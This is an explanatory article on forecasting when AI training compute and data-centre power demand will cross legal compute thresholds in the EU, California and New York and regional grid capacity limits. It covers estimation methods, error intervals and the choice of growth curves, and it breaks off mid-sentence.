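# Forecasting AI compute and power demand against legal thresholds and grid limits

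## The quantities, the limits and the arithmetic of a crossing

Forecasting AI compute and power demand against limits means estimating when, and how often, a fast-growing quantity will pass a limit. Some limits are set by law, as in the European Union, California and New York, which attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Others are physical, because a substation, or all of a region's power stations together, can deliver only so much electricity at once. Data centres, which house AI hardware, make up a large part of the new demand that utilities must now plan for. Regulators use these forecasts to judge how many models a law will soon cover, and grid planners use them to decide years in advance what to build.

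Forecasting is difficult because the records are short. Companies have sold access to large language models only since about 2020, and the quantities have grown so quickly that a modest change in an assumption can move a predicted date by years. Here, *limit* means either a *legal threshold*, which is a number above which duties apply, or a *capacity*, which is the most that a grid, site or supply chain can deliver.

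### Compute, power and energy

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, through an enormous quantity of arithmetic. One arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of steps. (FLOP is a count. FLOP per second is a speed, and describes a chip.) The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives two ways to estimate the total. The hardware-based estimate is

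C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak which the chips achieve. The architecture-based estimate, for large language models of the common dense transformer design, is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters learns from 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

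Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. If the chips average 40% of that speed, together they perform about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP over a 90-day run.

The same run's electricity use can be described in terms of power or energy, which are easy to confuse. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts (again an illustrative input), the run draws 28 MW and consumes about 60,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.06 TWh, in 90 days. A constant load of 1 GW consumes 8.76 TWh in a year.

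Public discussion of data centres is usually about annual energy, measured in TWh, while grid limits are nearly always limits on power, measured in GW. The strain on a grid comes from peak load, the highest power that customers draw in a period, which planners usually average over an hour. A region that consumes 500 TWh a year has an average load of 57 GW, but its peak could be 65 GW or 90 GW depending on its weather and industries. Comparing a forecast in TWh with a limit in GW therefore requires an assumption about how the load varies over the year.

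Training compute covers too wide a range for an ordinary chart. The Commission's small example and the thresholds in the American states differ by more than a factor of a thousand. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply the quantity by the same number and growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. The annual growth factor, g, is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so 50% growth means a factor of 1.5, and "5x a year" means 400% growth. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The *drift* is ln g, the average yearly increase in the logarithm of the quantity.

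### The legal thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate the risks and protect the models against theft and attack. The Council and the Parliament adopted a regulation amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The amendment didn't change the compute threshold, which is still 10^25 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a reproduction of the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

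Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model does not, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission may also designate a model on other criteria, regardless of its compute. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is therefore a good approximation of the number under the heavier duties, but it may be off by a few.

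Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Because developers allocate their chips well in advance, the Commission tells them in its guidelines to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The illustrative run above would pass 10^25 FLOP on its fifteenth day, but its developer would have known that from the plan, so the two weeks would have started before the run did. Outsiders might learn of the model only at its release, months later.

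Which compute counts toward the total is a matter of interpretation. The European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers may leave out evaluations and safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning (training by reward). They may also leave out the training of the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold while inheriting much of the ability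 of a parent far above it.

These guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They state how the Act will be enforced by the Commission, which has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The guidelines also allow a 30% error margin in the reported estimate, so even the company that owns the chips can be somewhat unsure whether it has crossed the threshold.

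Two other numbers from the guidelines also appear in forecasts. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects this rule to exempt most fine-tuning, according to its *General FAQ*. For the illustrative run, a third would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

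California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier models". *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes these as broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Because integer operations count, developers can't lower their total by moving part of their training to integer arithmetic, which some chips perform faster.

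New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same definition. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, *S. 8828*, again sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one intending to use that much compute, so a developer can come under the law on the first day of a run. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Forecasting how many companies will have these duties therefore requires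 forecasting revenue as well as compute.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the counting rules. The illustrative run, at 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the European threshold and below both American ones. If its developer spends 57 more days on reinforcement learning with the same chips at the same utilisation, the total passes 10^26. A data series that records only pre-training would not show the crossing.

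The US also briefly had a federal threshold. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that would have controlled, among other things, the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models whose training took 10^26 operations or more. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. A forecast of crossings of that line, made in 2024 or early 2025, could have been right about the compute and still have had no practical use.

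### The grid limits

Power limits apply at several scales, and a data centre can stay within one while exceeding another. The most local limit is the site's connection capacity, which is the power in MW that its transformers and lines can carry and its agreement with the utility allows. The illustrative run fits within a 40 MW connection, with room for about 8,500 more chips. A larger connection usually requires new equipment, and often a study of how the extra load would affect the lines upstream.

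A region's limit is harder to see, because its generating capacity on paper is always larger than the load planners will serve from it. Power stations break down, wind drops, and heatwaves can push demand above the forecast, so planners require a reserve margin of capacity above the expected peak. If a region has 100 GW of dependable capacity and a reserve requirement of 15% (illustrative figures), the highest peak it can plan for is 100 / 1.15, or about 87 GW. A forecaster who sets the limit at 100 GW will predict the crossing too late.

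The size of the reserve usually comes from a reliability standard. Planners in much of North America aim for "one day in ten years", meaning that they expect generation to fall short of demand on no more than 0.1 days a year on average. To test a power system, they simulate the year in question many times with different weather and breakdowns, and count the days with a shortage. With 1,000 simulated years, 100 shortage days meet the standard exactly. If a new group of data centres raises the count to 250, the region fails the standard, even though no single wire or power station has become overloaded. Because the standard limits the probability of a shortage, any equivalent limit in GW holds only for a particular mix of generators and pattern of load. Data centres that run day and night use up the reserve differently from air conditioners, which add most of their load on hot afternoons.

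Under Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted on 20 June 2025, customers with a demand of 75 MW or more face new requirements for connection and for cuts in an emergency, according to Sidley's *How New Law Transforms Large Load Power Projects in Texas* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* reports that the state's utility commission voted on 12 March 2026 to publish a draft of the detailed connection standards. With the power figure assumed above, 75 MW corresponds to about 53,000 chips on one site. Like the compute thresholds, the 75 MW threshold is not a physical limit, and a developer may well decide to build at 74 MW to stay below it.

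### Passing a threshold and running into capacity

A training run that passes the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP continues at the same speed, and only the developer's obligations change. A growth curve for training compute can therefore extend past the threshold and is just as meaningful above it. Some developers may choose to keep a model just under the threshold to avoid the obligations, and a forecaster can check the data for a cluster of models there.

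Capacity is different because supply and consumption on a power grid have to balance from moment to moment. Reserves and the short-term tolerance of equipment can cover a brief excess. If it lasts, the system's frequency falls, protective equipment disconnects, and operators have to cut customers off to save the rest. Served load is thus the smaller of two numbers:

served load = min(demand, capacity)

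When a demand curve rises above the capacity line, it shows what customers would draw if the grid could supply it. Some of the excess demand is delayed while projects wait for a connection. Developers meet some of it by installing gas turbines or batteries on their own sites, so the computing happens but the load never appears on the grid. The rest goes unmet, including demand from projects that move elsewhere or are never built.

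Texas shows how far requested load can exceed served load. In October 2025 the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, told regulators that 205 GW of large loads were waiting in its connection queue, 70% of it from data centres, according to Sidley. A year earlier the queue had held 56 GW. The highest load ERCOT had ever served was about 85.5 GW, in August 2023. The queue measures the power that developers ask for and is not a plausible forecast of served load, because the grid would have to more than triple to serve the whole queue on top of its existing peak.

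The Texas law also determines who must cut back when capacity runs out. Non-critical customers who connect to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025 can be cut off whenever the operator has to shed load, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Before shedding load, the operator can have utilities order large customers to switch to their backup generators or reduce their consumption, but only after using nearly every other reserve, according to COMPASS's (2025) summary of the act. For these customers, crossing the grid's limit means some hours without grid power. A company might tolerate that for a training run that can pause and resume, but much less easily for a service with users waiting.

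The distinction also affects how to read historical data. When a region is close to capacity, its measured load flattens, which may have nothing to do with customer demand. A curve fitted to that record will level off at the old capacity. A legal threshold doesn't flatten training compute in this way, though a shortage of chips or power could flatten it at some other level.

### Choosing the event to forecast

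The sentence "AI will pass the limit in 2028" is too vague for anyone to mark right or wrong. It leaves out which quantity, whose, and at what moment. Most forecasts in this field concern one of the following events:

- the first crossing, when any model or any load passes the line for the first time;
- the number of crossings by a date, such as the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028;
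- exceedance in the peak hour, when demand is greater than capacity in the most heavily loaded hour of a year.

The date of the first crossing depends on a single extreme case, so a forecast of when training compute will first reach 10^27 FLOP, for example, need only follow the few developers with the most hardware. The number of models above a threshold depends on the whole field, including companies several years behind the leaders, and it can rise quickly after the leaders have stopped growing. Models have already crossed the European threshold, and the count is what matters to regulators. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

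Counting models also requires a rule for what one model is. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model throughout its life. A company that releases five versions from one such run adds one model to the count, though a database of releases may well list five. A forecaster also has to choose which date to use for each model. It could be the day training starts, the day the running total of compute passes the threshold, the end of training or the public release, and these may be most of a year apart.

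A crossing needs a separate definition for electricity load, because load can fall back below a limit, while the size of the largest training run to date can never fall. Demand may exceed a region's capacity on two August afternoons and then stay 20 GW below it until the next summer, which would barely change annual energy use. A useful grid forecast therefore usually gives the probability that demand will exceed capacity in the peak hour of a given year, or the expected number of hours or days of shortage, as in the one-day-in-ten-years standard.

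### The time to a crossing

Once the event is clear, a first estimate of its date needs only three numbers: the present value of the quantity, the limit, and the annual growth factor. If the quantity is x now and multiplies by g each year, it will be x × g^t after t years. Setting this equal to the limit and taking logarithms gives

time to crossing = ln(limit / present value) / ln(annual growth factor)

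The numerator is the headroom, the logarithmic distance to the limit, and the denominator is the drift. Suppose the largest run stands at 10^25 FLOP and the limit is 10^26. The numerator is then ln 10, or 2.303. At growth of 5x a year, the denominator is ln 5, or 1.609, and the crossing is 1.4 years away. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth. All three growth factors are illustrative.

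| Annual growth factor | Doubling time | Time to close a tenfold gap | Shift in the date if the present value is 30% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2 months earlier |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 2.5 years | 3 months earlier |
| 1.5 | 21 months | 5.7 years | 8 months earlier |

The last column shows how far a 30% error, which the Commission tolerates in a provider's own estimate, would shift the crossing date. The shift is about two months at rapid growth and most of a year at slow growth. Uncertainty about the growth factor matters more throughout. Forecasts that assume 2.5x and 1.5x growth differ by more than three years on the date of the same crossing, and a few years of noisy data may not rule out either.

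The formula assumes that growth continues at a constant factor. It gives only the date when the quantity that x describes first crosses the limit, so it cannot be used to estimate how many other models will follow. For electricity, it gives the date when demand reaches capacity, but not the load served afterwards.

### Limits that move

The legal limits can also change. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the compute threshold "should be adjusted over time" as algorithms and hardware improve. Under Article 51, the Commission makes these adjustments when necessary through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department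 of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend any updates, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. New York's regulator must publish an annual report from 2028, including any amendments it recommends.

Raising a threshold tenfold once postpones the first crossing by ln 10 / ln g years, which at 5x a year is the same 1.4 years as before. Keeping the number of regulated models roughly steady would require repeated increases. A frontier-connected threshold rises automatically because it is set relative to the largest run so far.

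Grid capacity moves more gradually, upward as companies build power stations and lines and downward as old plants close. If the limit itself multiplies by h each year, the formula becomes

time to crossing = ln(limit / present value) / (ln g − ln h)

As another illustration, suppose a region has a peak of 75 GW and a limit of 90 GW. If the peak grows by 6% a year and the limit is fixed, they meet in 3.1 years. If the limit also grows, by 3% a year, they meet in 6.3 years. If the limit grows at least as fast as the peak, the peak never reaches it. Because power demand grows much more slowly than training compute, forecasting supply deserves nearly as much work as forecasting demand. For compute thresholds, the crossing date depends mainly on how fast compute grows, until the law changes.

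*Overshoot*, when the quantity passes the limit before those responsible have acted, is different from *over-forecast*, when the forecast turns out higher than what happens. A forecast that is too low makes overshoot more likely, but overshoot can also follow a perfect forecast. In the example with fixed capacity, demand reaches the limit in 3.1 years, so if a new transmission line takes five years to build, it will be finished too late even if work starts immediately. If the forecast is too high, a utility may build for data centres that never arrive and leave other customers to pay. Texas's draft connection rule, which includes financial commitments for large customers, is partly an attempt to reduce this risk, as Greenberg Traurig notes.

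## Building the data series and measuring its errors

The formula for the time to a crossing uses a present value and a growth factor, which a forecaster takes from a series of past values. Most of these past values are outsiders' estimates, because AI companies usually keep the compute behind their models secret and few data centres publish how much electricity they draw. A longer series averages out some of the resulting errors, but others still move the crossing date by years.

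### Estimating undisclosed compute

The research nonprofit Epoch AI keeps the main public database of AI models, with more than 3,700 entries going back to the 1950s. Epoch uses the developer's figure for a model's training compute when there is one, and otherwise estimates it from the model's design, hardware, cost or performance.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to these methods, recommends counting operations where there is enough information. For a dense language model, this is the same 6 × P × D calculation that the European Commission uses. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so P should include only those active parameters. An outsider who knows such a model's total parameter count, but not that only an eighth of the parameters are active (an illustrative figure), will overestimate its compute by a factor of eight.

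The hardware method uses the Commission's other formula, which multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation. Developers rarely report utilisation, but it is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, and within that range assuming 40% adds an error of at most a third. The two methods can agree closely when a developer publishes enough for both. Meta's Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million chip-hours at a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, that gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

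Sometimes only the training cost is public, and compute has to be estimated from it. For example, $40 million at $2 per chip-hour buys 20 million H100-hours, or about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the developer actually paid $4 an hour, the figure is half that. Epoch AI estimated the French model Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from its reported cost and a cloud company's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP almost entirely from Anthropic's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

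If even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and predicted each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. In one case the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

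That test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because it used models from developers who disclose their compute, such as Meta and Alibaba, while the method is meant for developers who don't. Epoch also declined to apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

### The error classes

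Epoch gives each entry a confidence label and defines each label as a 90% interval. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the figures, states the same intervals and describes the evidence behind each label. The last column of the table shows these intervals for a model estimated at 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical evidence | Chance that the true figure is above 10^26 |
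|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | the developer reports the number of chips and days | 85% |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | a detailed leak, or the size of a known data centre | 69% |
| Speculative | within a factor of about 31 | the compute of models with similar abilities | 63% |

The calculation assumes a log-normal error, meaning that the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. For a "likely" estimate, that distance is one order of magnitude, so the standard deviation is 1 / 1.645, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. The estimate is twice the threshold, which puts the threshold log10(2), or 0.30 orders of magnitude, below it. That is about half a standard deviation, so the true figure has a 69% chance of exceeding the threshold.

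When a speculative estimate puts a model at twice the threshold, the odds that the model is actually above it are thus not much better than even. The same uncertainty affects Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, from around mid-2025. Epoch identified 33 such models and named 22 more that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out.

The label applies to the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and training data size), so the compute figure may be somewhat more certain than its label indicates. A larger problem is the assumption that an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

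### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the pre-training run, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

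A similar correction came earlier, in March 2025, when Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model. Willison (2025) reproduced the note.

The disclosure gives no figure for any single model, and "most" means the largest could still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI companies' compute, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov roughly halved the estimate of the hardware behind those models, and considered the disclosure consistent with the bigger Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP.

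An upper limit is still useful data. If the developer of the model with the earlier "likely" estimate of 2 × 10^26 confirms that the true figure is below 10^26, only the lowest 31% of the original distribution remains, and the median falls to about 4.8 × 10^25, about a quarter of the first estimate. To keep this correction, a forecaster should enter the model as "below 10^26" rather than omit it, and use a fitting method that accepts limits as well as values.

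The right size of correction for other companies' estimates is harder to determine. Outsiders use the same methods for them, so the same bias may be present. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If that is true, the rivals' estimates may be less inflated. Two days before the disclosure, Our World in Data noted that the seven highest estimates in Epoch's database are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Correcting the Claude figures would therefore not change the record for the largest run, but it could lower a count of models above 10^26.

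### Independent, shared and growing errors

Errors that are independent from one model to the next make the growth factor less certain without pushing it in either direction. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of six estimates, one a year, each with an independent factor-of-10 interval. The standard error of the slope is

standard error = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where σ is the standard deviation of one estimate, t the year of each point and t̄ the average year. Here that is 0.61 / 4.18, or 0.145 orders of magnitude a year. If the fitted growth is 5x a year, which is roughly what Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020, the 90% range runs from 2.9x to 8.7x. With factor-of-3 intervals it would be 3.8x to 6.5x. Four models a year instead of one would also halve the standard error.

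More data doesn't reduce an error that all the points share. If every estimate is twice the true figure, the line has the right slope but sits too high, and the forecast is too early by one doubling time, which is five months if growth is 5x a year and 21 months if it is 1.5x. Definitions can also cause shared errors. A 6 × P × D estimate based on the size of the pre-training data leaves out reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data, so a series built that way is too low for legal purposes, even if every number in it is correct.

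Errors that grow over time are the most harmful because they distort both the level and the slope of the estimated trend. Benchmark-based estimates are prone to such errors because better algorithms let newer models reach a given score with less compute. A curve fitted to older models therefore overstates the compute of newer ones. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models in the exercise.

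Suppose that estimates were accurate four years ago and are now four times too high (illustrative figures). The overstatement has grown by a factor of 4^(1/4), or 1.41, each year, so apparent growth of 5x a year is really 3.5x. The latest model seems to be a tenth of the way to the limit but is only a fortieth. A forecast from the uncorrected estimates puts the crossing 1.4 years away, while the correct answer is ln 40 / ln 3.54, or 2.9 years.

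A forecaster can check for such a drift by fitting the line twice, once with all the models and once with only those whose developers reported their compute. If the second line is flatter, the estimates may be inflating the trend. The comparison is imperfect because developers who report their compute may also be increasing it at a different rate from those who don't.

### Which models are in the series

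Even perfect estimates would give a misleading trend if the database gained or lost certain kinds of model over time. Many analyses use only the models that Epoch AI marks as notable. Under Epoch's *Inclusion* rules, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or historical significance. It also qualifies if it cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars to train, or 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.

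The cost threshold therefore rises as the most expensive training run gets more expensive. If that run cost $500 million (an illustrative figure), a $3 million model would no longer qualify on cost, though it would have a few years earlier. This removes some small models from the recent end of the series and makes the trend across all notable models steeper. New models can rarely qualify through citations, which take years to accumulate.

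The data are least complete for the most recent models. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. An average over the last six months will therefore overweight large, well-known models, and will fall as Epoch adds smaller ones.

Secrecy can make the data series flatten near its end, even if compute growth hasn't slowed, if the missing models are among the largest. Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models in early December 2026 and found that about half had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The gaps also affect some companies more than others. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched for models above 10^23 FLOP and found 81 with enough information for an estimate and 86 more that might qualify. Including the unconfirmed models moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking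 of developers. Neither group includes models that companies never announced.

The forecaster must then choose which of the remaining models to fit:

- All notable models give the most points and describe the field as a whole. Their compute has grown about 4.3x a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.
- The top few at the time of release describe the frontier. Epoch AI found growth of 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024 for models that were in the top ten when they came out, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no significant difference in the slope between the top five, ten and fifteen.
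- Record holders alone match the definition of a first crossing, but there are few of them. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts this running maximum from Epoch's data.

A tenfold gap closes in 19 months at growth of 4.3x a year and in 17 months at 5.3x. So when a threshold will be crossed soon, an error in the present value matters more than the choice between these two growth rates.

A model may hold the compute record because its estimate is too high rather than because its training run was the largest. If five models each took exactly 10^26 FLOP, and each estimate has an independent factor-of-10 interval, the highest estimate will typically be about five times too high. That error stays in the running maximum until a larger estimate replaces it or someone revises it. The current record is Epoch's estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September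 2026.

To forecast when a model will first cross a threshold, it is usually safer to estimate the growth rate from the top five or ten models and use the largest model so far only for the present level, with its own error interval. A forecast of how many models will cross needs data on all models. These data are least complete well below the frontier, where Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models could easily be four times its count.

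### Series for electric power

For power, the first difficulty is that "a 300 MW data centre" can refer to several different quantities:

- *Requested load* is what the developer asks the utility to supply.
- *Contracted load* is what the utility has agreed to supply, often in stages over several years.
- *Installed load* is what the equipment on the site would draw if all of it ran at full power.
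- *Drawn load* is what the meter records, either as a peak or as an average.

For example, a site might request 300 MW, sign a contract for 200 MW, install 140 MW of equipment and draw 110 MW at its peak. Its materialisation rate, the share of the request that it eventually draws, would be 37%. ERCOT has measured such rates in Texas. Grid limits apply to the load a site draws at peak, but utilities usually keep customers' meter readings confidential.

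Forecasters therefore use substitutes, each of which measures something slightly different. Connection queues list requested load, and a developer considering several sites may appear more than once. Permits for buildings and backup generators set an upper bound on what a company may build. Satellite images show when a building is finished and how much cooling equipment is beside it, which suggests installed load but not how heavily the chips are used. Forecasters can also survey operators about drawn load directly, although operators may decline to answer.

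Chip shipments give a regular and up-to-date series, but estimating power demand from them takes several more steps. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, according to Epoch AI. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing capacity doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips each have more capacity. Neither growth rate measures growth in power demand, which also depends on the wattage of each chip. Shipment data also do not show which grid the chips will connect to, or when.

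Another common mistake is to confuse the power of the chips with the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI estimates the second from the first with

facility power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × PUE

Epoch multiplies chip power by a server overhead of 1.82 to cover the processors, memory and networking around the AI chips. This figure comes from an Nvidia server that draws 10.2 kW, of which its eight H100s account for 5.6 kW. To cover cooling and other losses, Epoch also multiplies by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. It assumes a PUE of 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. An H100 rated at 700 watts therefore needs about 1.4 kW at the facility level, the figure assumed earlier for the illustrative run.

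With these factors, 100,000 H100s have a chip power of 70 MW, a server power of 127 MW and a facility power of 138 MW. All three are peak figures from equipment ratings, and the average draw will be lower. Comparing the 70 MW with a site's connection capacity underestimates the load by about half. If data-centre load grows by 25% a year (again illustrative), that error alone puts the predicted date of reaching the limit about three years too late.

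Mixing different quantities in one series also distorts the growth rate. Suppose the illustrative site drew 60 MW three years ago and draws 110 MW now, which is growth of 22% a year. If the series uses the metered draw for the early figure but the 200 MW contract for the latest, growth appears to be 49% a year. The same error can occur across a region when a forecaster uses utility records for past years and company announcements for recent ones.

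### Recording the series

Definitions change even within one database. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the confidence labels became 90% intervals only in June 2024, and that the formula for power draw changed in May 2025. Epoch's documentation defines a frontier model as one in the top five by compute at its release, while Epoch AI puts it at the top ten in its answers to common questions. Anyone who wants to repeat or test a forecast later will need a record of:

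- the exact quantity and its unit, including which phases of training count, or whether power is requested, contracted, installed or drawn;
- the date that each point refers to, such as the start of training, the release, or the hour of peak load;
- the source and estimation method for each value, with its error interval;
- values known only as limits, such as "below 10^26 FLOP", kept as limits;
- errors that several points probably share, and any that may be growing;
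- the rule for including a model or site, and a list of known cases without a figure;
- the day of download and the version of the definitions, with a saved copy of the data, so that later revisions do not overwrite what the forecaster knew at the time.

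## Choosing the growth curve when there are few data points

The formula for the time to a crossing assumes that the quantity grows by the same factor every year. Several other growth curves usually fit a short series about as well. These curves are close together over the years with data but diverge afterwards, so the choice of curve can move the crossing date by years.

### The candidate curves

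In the formulas below, x is the starting value, t is the number of years since the start, g is the annual growth factor, and k = ln g is the drift. L is the *ceiling*, the level at which a curve flattens.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x + a × t | the quantity gains the same amount, a, every year |
| Exponential | x × g^t | it grows by the same percentage every year |
| Exponential with a change of slope | x × g₁^t until year b, then x × g₁^b × g₂^(t − b) | the growth factor changes once |
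| Logistic | L / (1 + (L/x − 1) × e^(−kt)) | growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached |
| Gompertz | L × (x/L)^(e^(−ct)) | growth slows, at a pace set by c, as the logarithmic distance to the ceiling shrinks |
| Capped | min(x × g^t, K(t)) | the quantity grows freely until it meets an outside constraint, K |

A straight line suits a quantity that a fixed workforce or factory adds to at a steady rate. If the quantity is compounding instead, the line falls further below it each year and gives too late a date for crossing the legal threshold or grid limit.

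Exponential growth produces further growth, as when revenue from one generation of AI models pays for the next. Forecasters usually go wrong by extending it for too long. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about once a month. Another year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000.

A change of slope represents a lasting change in what drives growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have overestimated sales almost sixfold. The opposite mistake is to take noise at the end of a series for a change of slope and extrapolate from the few points after the supposed change.

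The logistic curve is a symmetrical S, steepest at half its ceiling. Forecasters who use it tend to set the ceiling too low and predict the slowdown too soon. The Gompertz curve is steepest earlier, at 37% of its ceiling, and takes longer to flatten. Its percentage growth falls from the start, so it bends throughout on a logarithmic chart, while an early logistic curve is nearly straight. Forecasters who fit a Gompertz curve can therefore mistake a chance dip in early growth for the start of a long decline in growth.

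Capped growth is already used for served load. Its weak point is the constraint that sets the cap, which the forecaster has to estimate from other evidence. Developers may get around that constraint, or a different one may limit growth first.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is k × (1 − y/L), where y is the current value, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity is still growing at 99% of its initial rate. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from how much growth has slowed, and early on it has hardly slowed.

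Suppose two quantities both start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. By the time a pure exponential with that growth rate reaches 5, they stand at

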